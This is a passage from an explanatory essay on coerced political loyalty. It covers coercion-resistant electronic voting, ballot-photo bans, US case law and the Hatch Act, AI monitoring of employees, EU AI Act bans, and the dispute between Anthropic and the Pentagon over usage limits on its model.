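A simpler method is to let voters replace their votes. The teacher votes in the principal's office, then votes again at home, and only the last vote counts. *VoteAgain* (2020) proposes a system of this kind. It explains that the count must not reveal which votes it filtered out, because the principal could then see that the teacher had changed hers.

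| What the principal demands | With a replacement vote | With a fake credential |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the mayor while he watches | She votes again later | She uses the fake |
| Do so just before voting closes | She has no time to vote again | She uses the fake, having already cast her real vote |
| Hand over the credential | She cannot vote again online if he keeps it | She hands over the fake |
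| Vote for anybody at all | Her choice stays secret, but he gets the turnout he wanted | She can fool him unless he gets a list of who really voted |

*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) reports flaws in a voting protocol called Loki and argues that voters can defeat last-minute coercion only if they have set up a secret in advance. Estonia, Norway and Utah have let voters replace a vote they had already cast, but *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), a review of election security, finds it unclear whether this reduces coercion.

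The demand to vote, regardless of candidate, is the most relevant to Russia, where managers mostly checked turnout in September 2026. If Moscow employers did receive lists of online voters, a clerk could have cast a replacement vote for whomever she liked, but she would still have had to vote. Keeping participation secret requires separate protection. *VoteAgain* notes that fake-credential systems need anonymous channels, which hide who sent a ballot, to protect people ordered not to vote.

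Registration is another weak point. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) examined Civitas, a system based on the 2005 design, and found that a dishonest registration official could tell a coercer who had registered. A voter ordered not to register could not secretly disobey, and without registering she would not get the real credential that the rest of the scheme depends on.

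Fake credentials also have practical drawbacks. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, the work of counting in Civitas grows with the square of the number of ballots, so a hundred times as many ballots would take ten thousand times as much work. A later design called Athena avoids this. Voters can also confuse their real and fake credentials. In *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), researchers recruited 150 people in a Boston park to try a prototype. Of the 120 who received fake credentials, 96 percent understood what they were for, but 10 percent mistakenly voted with one and, in a real election, would have lost their votes without knowing it.

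These designs protect voters from employers and parties as long as enough of the people running the election are honest. They are much less effective where the government both coerces voters and runs the voting platform, as in Russia, and such a government has little reason to adopt them.

### Phones in the voting booth

Voters can use a phone to photograph a paper ballot and prove how they voted. In 2008 Italy made it an offence to take a phone or camera into the voting booth, and polling officials ask voters to leave theirs outside. Such a ban helps voters partly by giving them an excuse. An employee who sends no photo would otherwise appear to have disobeyed, but under the ban she can say that an official took her phone.

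Officials can't search everyone, and those who work for the patron may ignore violations. A ban also doesn't protect people who vote at home by post, where a relative or manager can inspect the ballot before it goes into the envelope. Some Russian employees fake their ballot photos, so a picture is imperfect proof, but a patron may still find it good enough to frighten people.

American courts have been wary of bans on ballot photos. In 2016, in *Rideout v. Gardner*, a federal appeals court struck down a New Hampshire law that forbade voters to publish pictures of their marked ballots, because the state had not shown that the pictures caused vote buying or intimidation and the law silenced people who wanted to show whom they supported. The ruling protects voters who want to share their ballots, but it makes refusing harder for others, since a boss can ask why an employee did not take a picture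 that the law allows. The lack of recorded cases is also weak evidence that intimidation isn't happening, because people under pressure seldom report it.

### Acts that have to be public

Election officials can hide individual votes because they need only the total. A rally, by contrast, is worth holding because people can see who came, or at least how many. A post that nobody could trace to its author would carry no more weight than any other anonymous comment, and a teacher's praise of the mayor is useful because her neighbours know her.

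Petitions are a partial exception. Cryptographers have designed online petitions that let people prove they are eligible to sign without giving their names, which would have protected the Venezuelans who asked for a recall vote. But a patron who compels signatures would not use such a system. He can demand a name on paper or, if the law forbids that, attendance at a meeting. Making one act secret protects people only from demands for that act, so for other acts the law has to forbid either the demand or punishment for refusing.

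### What American law forbids

In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court considered a rule that required pupils to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Schools had expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who refused for religious reasons. The court ruled that officials may not force citizens to declare a belief, whether about politics, religion or anything else. The ruling would stop a public school from ordering its pupils to praise the mayor, but it would not stop a private company from demanding the same praise, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

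Later rulings protect public employees' jobs. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a new Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, had dismissed Republican employees, including a bailiff and a process server. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not dismiss people for their party allegiance unless they held policymaking or confidential posts. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), which concerned two public defenders in New York, the court refined the exception so that the government must show that party membership is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well. Justice Stevens gave the example of a state university's football coach, who makes policy but whose party has no bearing on how well he coaches. In 1990 the court extended this protection to hiring, promotion and transfers.

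These rulings cover the exchange of public jobs for political support, but employees still have to prove why they lost out. A manager can claim that a clerk's work was poor, or that he would have dismissed her anyway. Electronic checks could help her, since a spreadsheet that compares rally attendance with bonuses is better evidence than a remembered conversation. This gives careful officials another reason to give orders orally, as those in Khabarovsk did. Small penalties are also hard to fight in court. Few people would sue over three reminders and an awkward talk with the deputy head, and this kind of pressure is easier to apply when checking takes little effort.

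*Barnette* and *Elrod* restrict only the government, so the miners whose managers told them to attend a Romney rally could not have relied on either case. Private employees depend on other laws, and their protection varies from state to state. California, for example, forbids employers to control their workers' political activities.

### The Hatch Act and automated enforcement

The Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from using their official position to influence an election, so a manager may not order staff to campaign for a candidate. A separate law makes it a crime to coerce federal employees into political activity, including voting. Neither law clearly covers a demand to praise an executive order, because both deal with parties, candidates and elections.

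The Hatch Act also limits employees' voluntary political activity. Most may campaign only when off duty, and those at intelligence and enforcement agencies face stricter limits even then. The president and vice president are exempt. Discipline of Senate-confirmed presidential appointees has traditionally been up to the president, who may have wanted their political help.

In *A System Under Artificially Intelligent Strain*, a student note in a Georgetown law journal, Comfort (2025) asks what would happen if agencies used AI to enforce these rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs already had software that could record every keystroke and alert supervisors to specified words, though it was unclear whether anyone used it for Hatch Act cases. Such software could flag an employee who typed a candidate's name into a search box and deleted it before searching. Comfort compares this with the tax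 authority's fraud filters, which were wrong about 62 percent of the returns they flagged in 2020 and 47 percent in 2022.

The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates Hatch Act complaints, received 6,251 new cases of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year. Software that wrongly flagged one in 200 of the roughly two million federal employees in a year would produce 10,000 false alarms. Comfort expects the office to become more selective about which cases it investigates.

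Exposing employees' politics may be a greater danger than overload. A system that agencies bought to keep the civil service neutral would hold everything employees had typed about candidates, and so would give a future patron a list of their political views. Searching managers' messages for orders to attend rallies would be safer, because it would involve fewer people and target those with the power to coerce.

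### The EU's bans on social scoring and emotion inference

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break the bans have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine public authorities, which are often the patrons in cases of compelled loyalty.

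The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to what the person did or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A city that used AI to score teachers' posts all year and cut the bonuses of the least enthusiastic would probably break this rule. A single check of who came to a rally might not, because it does not rate anyone over time. The ban also would not cover a simple program that checked a staff list against a list of people who shared a post, because basic data processing does not count as AI under the Act.

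A second ban forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU employer therefore could not use a device like the one in Hefei to measure employees' gratitude. A further ban covers sorting people by political opinions that AI has inferred from biometric data. But the emotion ban does not cover a language model that scores the warmth of a written comment, because the model uses no biometric data. None of the Act applies to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and some of the agencies most interested in loyalty work in those areas.

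### Can AI developers refuse?

AI developers also set their own limits. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, for instance, prohibited social scoring and most inference of emotions at work. With ordinary customers, developers can watch for misuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse. They have much less control over a government that runs the model on its own systems.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how far a supplier can hold a government to such limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked its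 model, Claude, and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The same gap exists for loyalty checks, although the dispute was not about them. A government can often lawfully collect public posts one by one, and AI makes it practical to read all of them.

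Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Three days later President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

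Two courts have since disagreed about Hegseth's decision, which he based on two separate laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one of them. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

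On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

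Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

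The government makes a practical argument and a democratic one against supplier vetoes. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that sided with the government, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits, and a commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. The democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Both arguments are weaker for domestic surveillance, where a delay is less likely to lead to deaths and the people being watched include the voters who are supposed to hold the president to account.

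"Veto" also overstates what one company can do. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal with safeguards that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater". A refusal can just send the government to another supplier. Refusals may also become rarer if they are expensive. Anthropic says being designated a supply-chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it argues that the September ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, also complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk.

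Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make refusals even less effective. Mali's government switched models after Anthropic's ban, showing that a state with a few programmers does not need any one supplier's permission.

A developer's refusal would matter more to a patron without programmers, such as a head teacher who pastes forty screenshots into a commercial chatbot and asks who has not praised the mayor. A ban on mass surveillance would not clearly cover such a small request, so the developer would need a rule against checking people's political loyalty. The head teacher could still read the screenshots himself, but checking thousands of teachers across a city without the chatbot would take many more people.
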